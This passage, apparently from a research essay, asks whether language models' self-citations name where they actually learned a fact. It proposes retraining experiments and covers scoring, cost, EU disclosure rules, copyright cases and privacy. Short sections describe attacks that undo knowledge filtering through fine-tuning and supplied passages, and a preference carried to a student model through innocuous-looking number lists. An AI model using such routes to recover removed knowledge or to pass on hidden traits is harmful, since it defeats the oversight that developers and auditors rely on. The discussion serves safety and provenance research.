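Duplicates can lower $s$. If two documents give the depth of Lake Varrow, each under its own title, the model might learn the depth mainly from one and cite the other. Duplicates also make the usual citation scores unreliable. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions, each with 15 candidate passages in the prompt. For 47 of them (24%), a non-gold passage supported the same fact as a gold passage. We expect more such cases in a training corpus, which contains far more than 15 documents.

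Later paraphrases, including the synthetic text in active indexing, have a similar effect. A model that learned a survey's figure from a paraphrase could cite the survey, and removing the survey from training would then change little.

The answer and the citation can also have different causes if the model knew the fact before developers added the identifiers. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the model probably already knew the answers to many of the scientific questions. If they had left a paper out of the further training, the model might have stopped citing it but still given the same answer.

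### Three experiments on invented facts

To tell the two hypotheses apart, experimenters would have to teach the fact and the pairing separately. Invented facts are best because they can't have appeared in the model's earlier training. The documents should also have invented titles that suit every fact equally well. When Huang and colleagues gave a small model the text of scientific papers it had not been further trained on, it still ranked the right title first for 9.7% of them.

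#### Split sources

This experiment would teach a model a fact in document A and use separate text to link that fact to document B's identifier. For example, the *Halden Gazetteer* could give the depth of Lake Varrow, while many other pages cite the *Varrow Basin Survey* for the depth without stating it. The gazetteer's title would appear after some of its other entries so that the model could learn the name. Models trained only on the pages that mention the survey should do no better than chance when asked for the depth. If they do better, they are learning the depth from those pages as well as its link to the survey.

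A second group of models would learn the depth from a newspaper article, with everything else unchanged. These models should cite the newspaper rather than the gazetteer only if they have some access to the origin of the fact.

#### Late labels

The experimenters would first teach the model all the facts from documents without identifiers, then add the identifiers in a later stage. The later text would name the source without repeating the fact, as in "Which document gives the depth of Lake Varrow? The *Halden Gazetteer*." Accurate citation after this stage would show that the model can cite correctly using labels it learned after the facts, so high accuracy could no longer count as evidence that it has access to the causal origin of its knowledge.

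The later stage could label some facts with the wrong document. Under the pairing hypothesis, the model should learn these wrong labels as easily as right ones. The later stage would leave other facts unlabelled but label different facts from the same documents. If each document covered unrelated subjects, the model couldn't work out the source of an unlabelled fact from its topic. If it still named the right document more often than chance, it must have retained something about which facts it learned together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a faint trace like this for whole training stages.

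The experimenters would also need to retest the answers after adding the labels, because later training can damage earlier knowledge. When Huang and colleagues further trained a model only on the RepliQA articles and their titles, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56.0% to 49.5%. Most of this drop also occurred when they trained without the titles, so the main cause was training on such narrow text.

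#### Removing the cited document

In the removal experiment, each fact would have two supporting documents. The experimenters would ask the model for a source, then retrain it once without the document it cited and once without the other document. They would compare how much the answer's probability drops in each case.

Researchers who retrain a model without some of its data should replace that data with unrelated text, so that every model trains for the same number of steps. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that otherwise large datasets seem more influential than they are, because the models trained without them also train for fewer steps.

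The common cause could still mislead the experimenters, because a document that states a fact many times, with its title after each statement, both teaches the fact well and strongly pairs it with the title. They would therefore have to vary the teaching and the pairing separately. One document could state the fact five times and give its title once. Another could state the fact once, with five additional pages naming that document as the source without stating the fact.

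Extra practice could also confound the results. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen averaged 84.5% on the five tasks when trained with tags, and 52.6% after the same training stages without them. One possible reason is that their method presents each example in more than one version.

| Experiment | Origin hypothesis predicts | Pairing hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Split sources | The model cites A, and the citation changes if another document teaches the fact | The model cites B, whichever document teaches the fact |
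| Late labels | The model learns true labels more easily than false ones, and can name the source of unlabelled facts | The model learns true and false labels equally well, and is at chance on unlabelled facts |
| Removing the cited document | The answer's probability drops more than after removing the uncited document | The two drops are equal on average |

The results could fall between these predictions. For example, if the model cited B for 70% of the facts and A for 25%, pairing would be the main influence on its citations but perhaps not the only one.

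The experimenters should also check that the documents taught the model the facts. Sindlinger and colleagues did this by using only facts that a model failed to learn without the relevant sentences. On one of their two corpora, only 52 facts passed. This is another reason to use invented facts, since most of them should pass.

### Scoring the agreement

The simplest score compares citations with an influence estimate. For $n$ answers, let $c_i$ be the document that the model cites for answer $i$, and let $I(d,i)$ be the estimated influence of document $d$ on that answer. The top-rank agreement is the share of answers for which the cited document has the highest influence:

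$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[c_i = \arg\max_d I(d,i)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

For retraining, the natural score is the removal drop relative to a control. Let $\Delta(d)$ be the average fall in the answer's probability after removing document $d$, and let $u$ be an unrelated document of the same length. The adjusted drop is

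$$A(d) = \Delta(d) - \Delta(u).$$

Suppose both the gazetteer and the survey are in the training data and the model cites the survey. When the model is trained on all the documents, the average probability of "214 metres" is 0.70. It is 0.68 without an unrelated document, 0.66 without the survey and 0.20 without the gazetteer. The adjusted drop is therefore 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 for the survey and 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 for the gazetteer. The model has cited a document that supports the answer but barely influenced it.

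Experimenters can use the adjusted drops to classify documents as influential or non-influential, leaving out borderline cases as Zhou and colleagues did with suggestions in the prompt. They can then score the citations by balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of influential documents that the model cites and the share of non-influential documents that it doesn't cite.

In a hypothetical test of ten facts, each fact has one influential and one non-influential supporting document. The model cites the influential document for six facts, the non-influential one for three and an irrelevant document for one. Nine of the ten citations support the claim, so the model scores 90% on the usual test. But it cites only six of the ten influential documents and leaves seven of the ten non-influential ones uncited, so its balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65. A model that chose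 between the two supporting documents at random would score 0.50. If an influence estimate ranked the cited document first for four of the ten facts, the top-rank agreement would be 0.4.

Balanced accuracy is informative only if the experimenters choose the non-influential documents carefully. Suppose they included every non-influential document in a corpus of 1,000. There would be 9,990 pairs of a fact and a non-influential document, and the model would have cited only four of them. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.65 to 0.80 with the same citations, because the model can easily avoid citing hundreds of irrelevant documents. The comparison should therefore use non-influential documents that also support the claim.

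A single citation also can't identify several influential documents. If two documents each suffice to teach a model a fact, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both eliminates the answer. Citing only one of the documents would describe the causal origin incompletely, and experimenters would need to measure the effect of removing both together as well as each one separately.

### Cost

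Huang and colleagues report that continued pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model took between 43 and 320 GPU-hours on H200 graphics processors. The longest run, which used active indexing, took 80 hours on four processors.

One retraining run can test many invented facts at once. Retraining separately for every document would take far too much compute. With 1,000 facts, two supporting documents for each and five seeds, it would require 10,000 runs, or at least 430,000 GPU-hours. Instead, the experimenters could divide the facts into four groups. In each run, one group would keep both documents, two groups would each lose a different one, and the last group would lose both. The groups would rotate so that every fact is tested in all four conditions over four runs. Five seeds would then require 20 runs. Each run also removes documents about other facts, so it includes the control for unrelated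 removals.

If each of the other two experiments also needed about 20 runs, the total would be 60 runs:

| Training data | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 60 runs | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus with active indexing | 320 | 19,200 | about 200 days |
| Full corpus with passive indexing | 43 | 2,580 | about 27 days |
| RepliQA with extensive active indexing | about 16 | about 960 | about 10 days |

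The last row is an estimate from the token count. The RepliQA articles and the largest set of synthetic text about them contain about 150 million tokens, and training makes three passes over them at about 28 million tokens per GPU-hour. These figures exclude instruction tuning and writing the synthetic text, but they suggest that a university group could run the experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing their own study, which used much smaller models and a single seed, would take about 730 GPU-hours.

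Testing many facts in one run assumes that the facts don't interfere with one another. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing text sometimes improved answers to other questions. For instance, a model that had read less about Warsaw might stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Experimenters could reduce this interference by giving each invented fact its own distinctive answer.

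The results would apply most directly to facts a model learns in continued pretraining. A model might store facts differently when it learns them during its original pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, and repeating the experiments at that stage would take far more compute.

### Why influence estimates alone would not settle the question

Comparing citations with influence estimates would take even less compute, because it doesn't require retraining. Li and colleagues have already scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues' largest training set would come to about 1.5 million sequences at the sequence length they used, so this comparison is probably already feasible for models like theirs.

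Disagreement would be hard to interpret, though, because the estimates are often wrong. If an estimate ranks the true origin first for 40% of facts, a model that always cited the true origin would have a top-rank agreement of only 0.4. A model that chose titles by topic might score higher if the estimate also tended to favour passages on the right topic.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on what researchers trace. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on grammatical patterns as well as facts. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both of the fact's entities. Good results on grammar therefore don't show that the estimates reliably identify the source of a fact.

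*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets influence scores as describing the finished model rather than the results of retraining. On this reading, an accurate influence estimate could disagree with a citation that correctly named the causal origin.

Agreement would also not settle whether the model has access to the origin of its knowledge. If each document in the corpus teaches a fact under its own title, the model learns both the fact and the title from the same document. Its self-citations would then agree with influence estimates and retraining even without such access.

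The estimates would be more useful in the split-source experiment, where researchers could calculate influence on the answer and on the cited title separately. If the pairing hypothesis is right, the gazetteer should have a high influence on "214 metres", and the pages that mention the survey should have a high influence on the survey's title. Researchers could check the estimates by retraining the model without each set of pages.

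Researchers could also compare how well different methods identify the most influential documents. Nadkarni and colleagues did something similar with two search methods, replacing the documents each method selected and retraining the model. Documents selected by BM25 generally had a larger effect than those selected by a method that searches by meaning, even when the numbers of documents were equal. They suggest that influence functions could be used to select documents in the same way, and self-citations could be too. For each invented fact, researchers would select one document using BM25, one using an influence estimate and one using the model's self-citation. If removing the documents the model cited lowered the answers' probabilities no more than removing those BM25 selected, self-citations would identify causal origins no better than an ordinary text search.

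## What can model-reported sources be used for?

How useful a self-citation is depends on what the person asking for it needs. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a document that supports it. A publisher that wants payment for its part in an answer needs evidence that its documents influenced the answer. An auditor who wants to know what a company trained its model on needs complete provenance, a full record of the training data. A self-citation can meet the reader's need even if it contains no information about causal origin.

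### Checking a claim

If a model cites the *Varrow Basin Survey* for the depth of Lake Varrow, a user can check the figure there, even if the model learned it from a gazetteer.

The main argument for self-citation is that it works without search. Huang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may have no web access, or the user may have switched search off. The retrieval system they compared it with also needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question, whereas a model has to be trained to cite only once.

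They also tested the effect of poor search results. They gave a retrieval system five documents per question and varied the quality by mixing results from BM25, the weaker search method in their setup, with results from a stronger one. The model that cited from its weights did much better than the retrieval system when retrieval was poor, but worse when retrieval was good. Systems that combined the two generally did best, though not as well as picking the better of the two outputs for each question would have done.

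Self-citations are useful as leads, but the reader still has to open the cited document, because even the trained models often cited documents that didn't support the claim. A reader without internet access can't check a citation until later.

A document that supports one answer is also little evidence that the model's other answers are correct. If the model learned the depths of many lakes from an unreliable website, its answer for Lake Varrow may match the survey while its answers for the other lakes are wrong.

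### What the EU requires developers to disclose

Huang and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason to link answers to training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. The summary covers every stage of training, but providers don't have to report documents that a model only retrieves when it answers.

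| Source of the training data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The crawlers, dates and types of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
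| Users | Whether the developer used their data, and from which services |
| Other AI models | Names of models on the market, and information about any others |

The developer doesn't have to list individual works. If the *Halden Gazetteer* had a small website outside the top 10%, the summary could omit it even though the model had trained on every page. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. The sizes are also very rough, because developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both the 4.6 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo-2-32B and a collection a thousandth of that size.

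The duty to publish summaries has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

The summary covers all the training data, but it identifies few individual documents and doesn't connect any of them to an answer. Self-citations do identify individual documents, though they can't provide a complete list. Huang and colleagues also mention a separate requirement that high-risk AI systems provide information that helps explain their output. A self-citation would arguably serve that purpose only if the cited document had influenced the output.

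### Evidence of training in copyright cases

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained its chatbot Gemini on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in answers. In a non-binding opinion published on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. He considered those questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles.

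Szpunar also thought that EU law generally allows developers to train on protected works. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that this applies only if the developer has lawful access and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. A publisher that has opted out therefore has a strong reason to find out whether a developer used its articles anyway. In *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), European Publishers Council director Angela Mills Wade objects that publishers often lack the information to establish this, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean their work wasn't used.

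A chatbot's citation may not show where it learned a fact. Gemini can retrieve articles while it answers, so a citation might come from a web search. Even with search off, the model could have learned an article's title from other pages that cite it. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that Szpunar said copyright protects the form of expression and not the "mere facts". A model that learned a fact from an article has therefore not necessarily copied anything that copyright protects.

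Judges in Munich had stronger evidence when they decided a case against OpenAI in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data but disputed whether the models had memorised them. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, without letting it search online. They also asked who had written the lyrics. The judges found memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the chatbot's output. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that they ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

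OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of their training data, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). In July 2026, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI model generates music. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), Suno also accepted that it had trained on the works, and GEMA again relied on outputs from simple prompts. The court added that meeting the AI Act's disclosure duties does not protect a developer from copyright claims.

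Long passages of reproduced text are much better evidence of training than a title. A model can learn a title from a bibliography, but it can hardly reproduce a whole song without having trained on some text that contains the lyrics, though that text might be a fan's website. According to the Munich judgment, models can reproduce text because it appeared on many public websites. This makes little difference to a songwriter, whose words are the same on every site, but a website owner couldn't use the output to prove that the developer had used their site.

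A model can also train on a work and reproduce almost none of it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case about Meta's training on books, an expert used prompts designed to make the models reproduce text from the books. Taylor Wessing reports that no model produced more than fifty words and punctuation marks. Meta had trained its models not to output memorised text.

### What a named or missing title shows

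Models sometimes fabricate references, and they can name real works they never trained on or fail to name works they did train on. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy on Huang and colleagues' questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations named the gold paper. A model can therefore answer very well while its citations give no sign of what it trained on, though this result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had trained on those papers.

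A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an auditor might learn. Suppose a model names 30% of the books it trained on when asked about their contents, and 20% of similar books that it knows only from reviews. If half of the books under investigation were in the training data, the probability that a named book was among them is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 60\%.$$

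For a book that the model doesn't name, the probability that it was in the training data is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.80), or about 47%. Both probabilities are close to the 50% the auditor started with. To find the two rates, the auditor would need some books known to be in the training data and some known not to be, which usually requires the developer's records.

### Developers choose what a model can cite

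Developers decide which documents have identifiers, and a model trained to cite those identifiers is unlikely to name a document without one. Huang and colleagues, for example, merged near-duplicates and limited the model's citations to a fixed list of titles. These choices were sensible for an experiment, and the limit prevented fabricated references. But a model that can only choose from a list will cite something on it even if it learned the fact elsewhere.

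Developers can also favour some sources without including anything false in the training data. When Huang and colleagues increased the amount of synthetic text about invented articles to 16 times the length of the articles, citation precision was still rising. So a company could probably make its model cite a business partner more often by generating more synthetic text about the partner's articles. The researchers didn't test this directly, because they varied the amount of text for all documents together.

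A dishonest developer could train the model to name the developer's preferred sources, similar to the tag spoofing that Mo and colleagues warn about. An auditor who relies on self-citations would need to know which documents have identifiers and how the developer trained the model to use them.

### Corpus search and training logs

Auditors with access to the training data can search it directly. They would learn more from a training log, which records the documents in each batch and their order. The table compares what each kind of evidence can establish.

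| Evidence | Was the document in the training data? | Did it influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Search of the training data | Yes, if the search covers the data actually used | No |
| Training log | Yes, and when the model trained on it | No |
| Retraining without the document | Only if the experimenters have the original data | Yes, given enough runs |

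Developers usually filter a collection before training, so a search of the unfiltered collection can return documents the model never trained on. A search can also miss documents that the developers have paraphrased. OLMoTrace, for example, finds only exact wording. The program that Li and colleagues trained handles differences in wording better, but it looks for documents that support an answer rather than documents that influenced it.

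A complete training log is harder to misread than a source reported by the model. With the original data, starting weights and random seed, researchers could also repeat the training run with one document removed. But a log of synthetic questions and answers might not show which article they came from, so developers would have to record how they generated the text as well as when they used it.

### Paying sources by citation

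Developers could also pay a source each time their model cites it. At present, they can pay for licences before training. GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026, according to Bristows, and the European Publishers Council supports negotiated licences.

Whether this is fair depends on what the payment is for. If it rewards a publisher for giving readers a page where they can check a claim, the page only has to support the claim. The developer could then pay the publisher of the *Varrow Basin Survey*, even though the model never trained on the survey. But if the payment is for helping to train the model, it should go to the gazetteer's publisher, and a developer who relied on the model's citations would pay the wrong publisher.

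Individual errors might matter less if they cancelled out over millions of answers. Let $a$ be the share of citations that name the right source, $p$ the share of payments that a publisher deserves, and $e$ its share of the wrong citations. The publisher then receives

$$\text{share of payments} = a\,p + (1-a)\,e.$$

If a publisher's share of the wrong citations ($e$) equals the share of payments it deserves ($p$), it gets the right amount however often the model is wrong. But publishers with broad titles might receive more than their share of the wrong citations because of title lures. Suppose a publisher deserves 1% of the payments but gets 3% of the wrong citations. At the 32.6% precision of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about scientific papers, it would receive about 2.3% of the payments, more than twice what it deserves. That precision measures how often citations match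 the gold document, which may not be where the model learned the answer, so payments meant to reflect causal origin could be further off.

Publishers would also have a reason to repeat their names after every fact. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the model cited much better when a document's identifier followed every sentence.

Paying publishers according to the effect of removing each document would avoid some of these problems. But if either of two documents is enough to teach the model a fact, their publishers might get nothing unless the developer also measured the effect of removing both and split the payment.

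### Private and proprietary sources

Naming a source can reveal information that the answer does not. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its internal files, including one called "Settlement with R. Maddox, March 2025". If the chatbot cites this file when asked about company policy, the user learns that there was a settlement, even if the answer gives none of its terms.

In active indexing, nearly half of the synthetic text trains the model to recall a document's contents from its title. This is useful for an encyclopedia article, but if the document is a private file, a user who knows its title might be able to get the model to reveal its contents, such as the terms of an agreement. Huang and colleagues used public and invented documents, so their experiments didn't test this risk.

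The Commission's template lets developers withhold some of this information. They don't have to name private datasets obtained from third parties unless their use is publicly known, and they can keep the details of licensed data confidential. A model that cited individual files could therefore disclose more than the law requires, possibly against the wishes of the people who supplied them.

Developers could identify documents by random codes and keep the list of matching titles private. But in Huang and colleagues' early test, a small model recalled titles far better than number codes. Developers could instead give identifiers only to public documents. The model might then cite a public page for a fact it had learned from a private file, so its citations would hide the private sources from an auditor as well as other users.

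A wrong citation can also harm the person it names. GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI included claims that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. The Munich court dismissed those claims.

### Hazardous knowledge

If developers ask a model where it learned something dangerous and delete the document it names, the model will still have the knowledge, because the knowledge is in its weights. To try to remove it, they would have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Even after retraining, the model might still have the knowledge, because it may never have depended on the cited document or because other documents may teach the same thing. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, a model retrained without the sentences most likely to have taught it the right answers still gave many of them.

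In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to a whole topic, biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the unfiltered data and others on filtered data.

The filter had up to two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. This flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The stronger version of the filter removed everything flagged. The weaker version did the same in pretraining, but in the final 50 billion tokens it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless. This cut the share removed in that part of training from 9.36% to 4.96%. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

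O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. Choosing the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

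Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the topic. The models were substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. People had undone earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, within several hundred steps or fewer.

The experiment is in effect a retraining counterfactual for a very large group of documents. It shows that much of the model's knowledge of the topic came from the removed documents as a group, but not which of them mattered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too many documents, so many of them may have contributed nothing. A list of self-citations would be a poor substitute for this filter because it would include only the documents the model named.

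Models trained on filtered data could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one in the prompt. A model with a search tool might therefore recover information that its developers had removed from training. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a topic, helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The questions also test factual knowledge related to the threat, not whether a model could help someone cause harm.

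### Knowledge that no document states

A model can also combine facts from several documents. Suppose the *Halden Gazetteer* puts the surface of Lake Varrow at 480 metres above sea level, and a newspaper says the lake is 214 metres deep. A model trained on both could work out that the deepest point is 266 metres above sea level, even if no document gives that figure. Removing either document from the training data might eliminate the answer. Neither document supports the answer alone, so a single citation would give the reader only half of the evidence.

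The same can happen with hazardous knowledge. If each document is harmless by itself, a filter that judges them one at a time may keep them all. Filtering by topic helps when the documents share a subject, but a model could also combine facts from documents on different subjects.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a case in which the training documents appear unrelated to what the model learned. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, filtered the output so that it contained only numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student started from different base models, so it seems to depend on similarities between their weights rather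 than on a hidden message that any reader could decode.

The student learned a preference rather than a fact, but the problem for citation is the same. The lists caused the preference, yet none of them mentions owls. If the student cited one of the lists, it would be naming part of the cause, but a reader who opened that list would find no support for the answer. A filter for text about owls would also have removed nothing.

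The most useful record in this case would show which model generated the numbers and how its developers had prepared it. The Commission's template covers part of this, since developers must name models on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. They don't have to disclose every instruction they gave those models, so the summary might identify the teacher model without revealing its preference for owls.

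### Choosing documents for a removal test

Self-citations could still help researchers decide which documents to test by retraining, especially if the model gives several candidates. Given only a question about an invented article and its own answer, Huang and colleagues' model ranked the right title first out of 6,822 just over half the time, and in the top ten 88.4% of the time.

If a model names ten documents as the source of a fact, researchers could remove them, along with any paraphrases or synthetic text based on them, and retrain the model. If it could no longer state the fact, at least one of the removed documents probably mattered. If it still could, either it had learned the fact elsewhere or the remaining documents were enough to teach it. The list might be much less useful for facts learned in ordinary pretraining, where the model could name ten documents that it knew only from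 other people's citations. Retraining would expose this mistake, but checking whether the documents support the claim would not.

If a single document on the list had taught the fact, researchers could find it by repeatedly dividing the candidates in half and removing one half. For ten documents, this would take at most four more rounds. With five seeds per round and five control runs, the whole search would need 30 training runs. Removing each of the 6,822 articles separately, with five seeds for each, would need 34,110.
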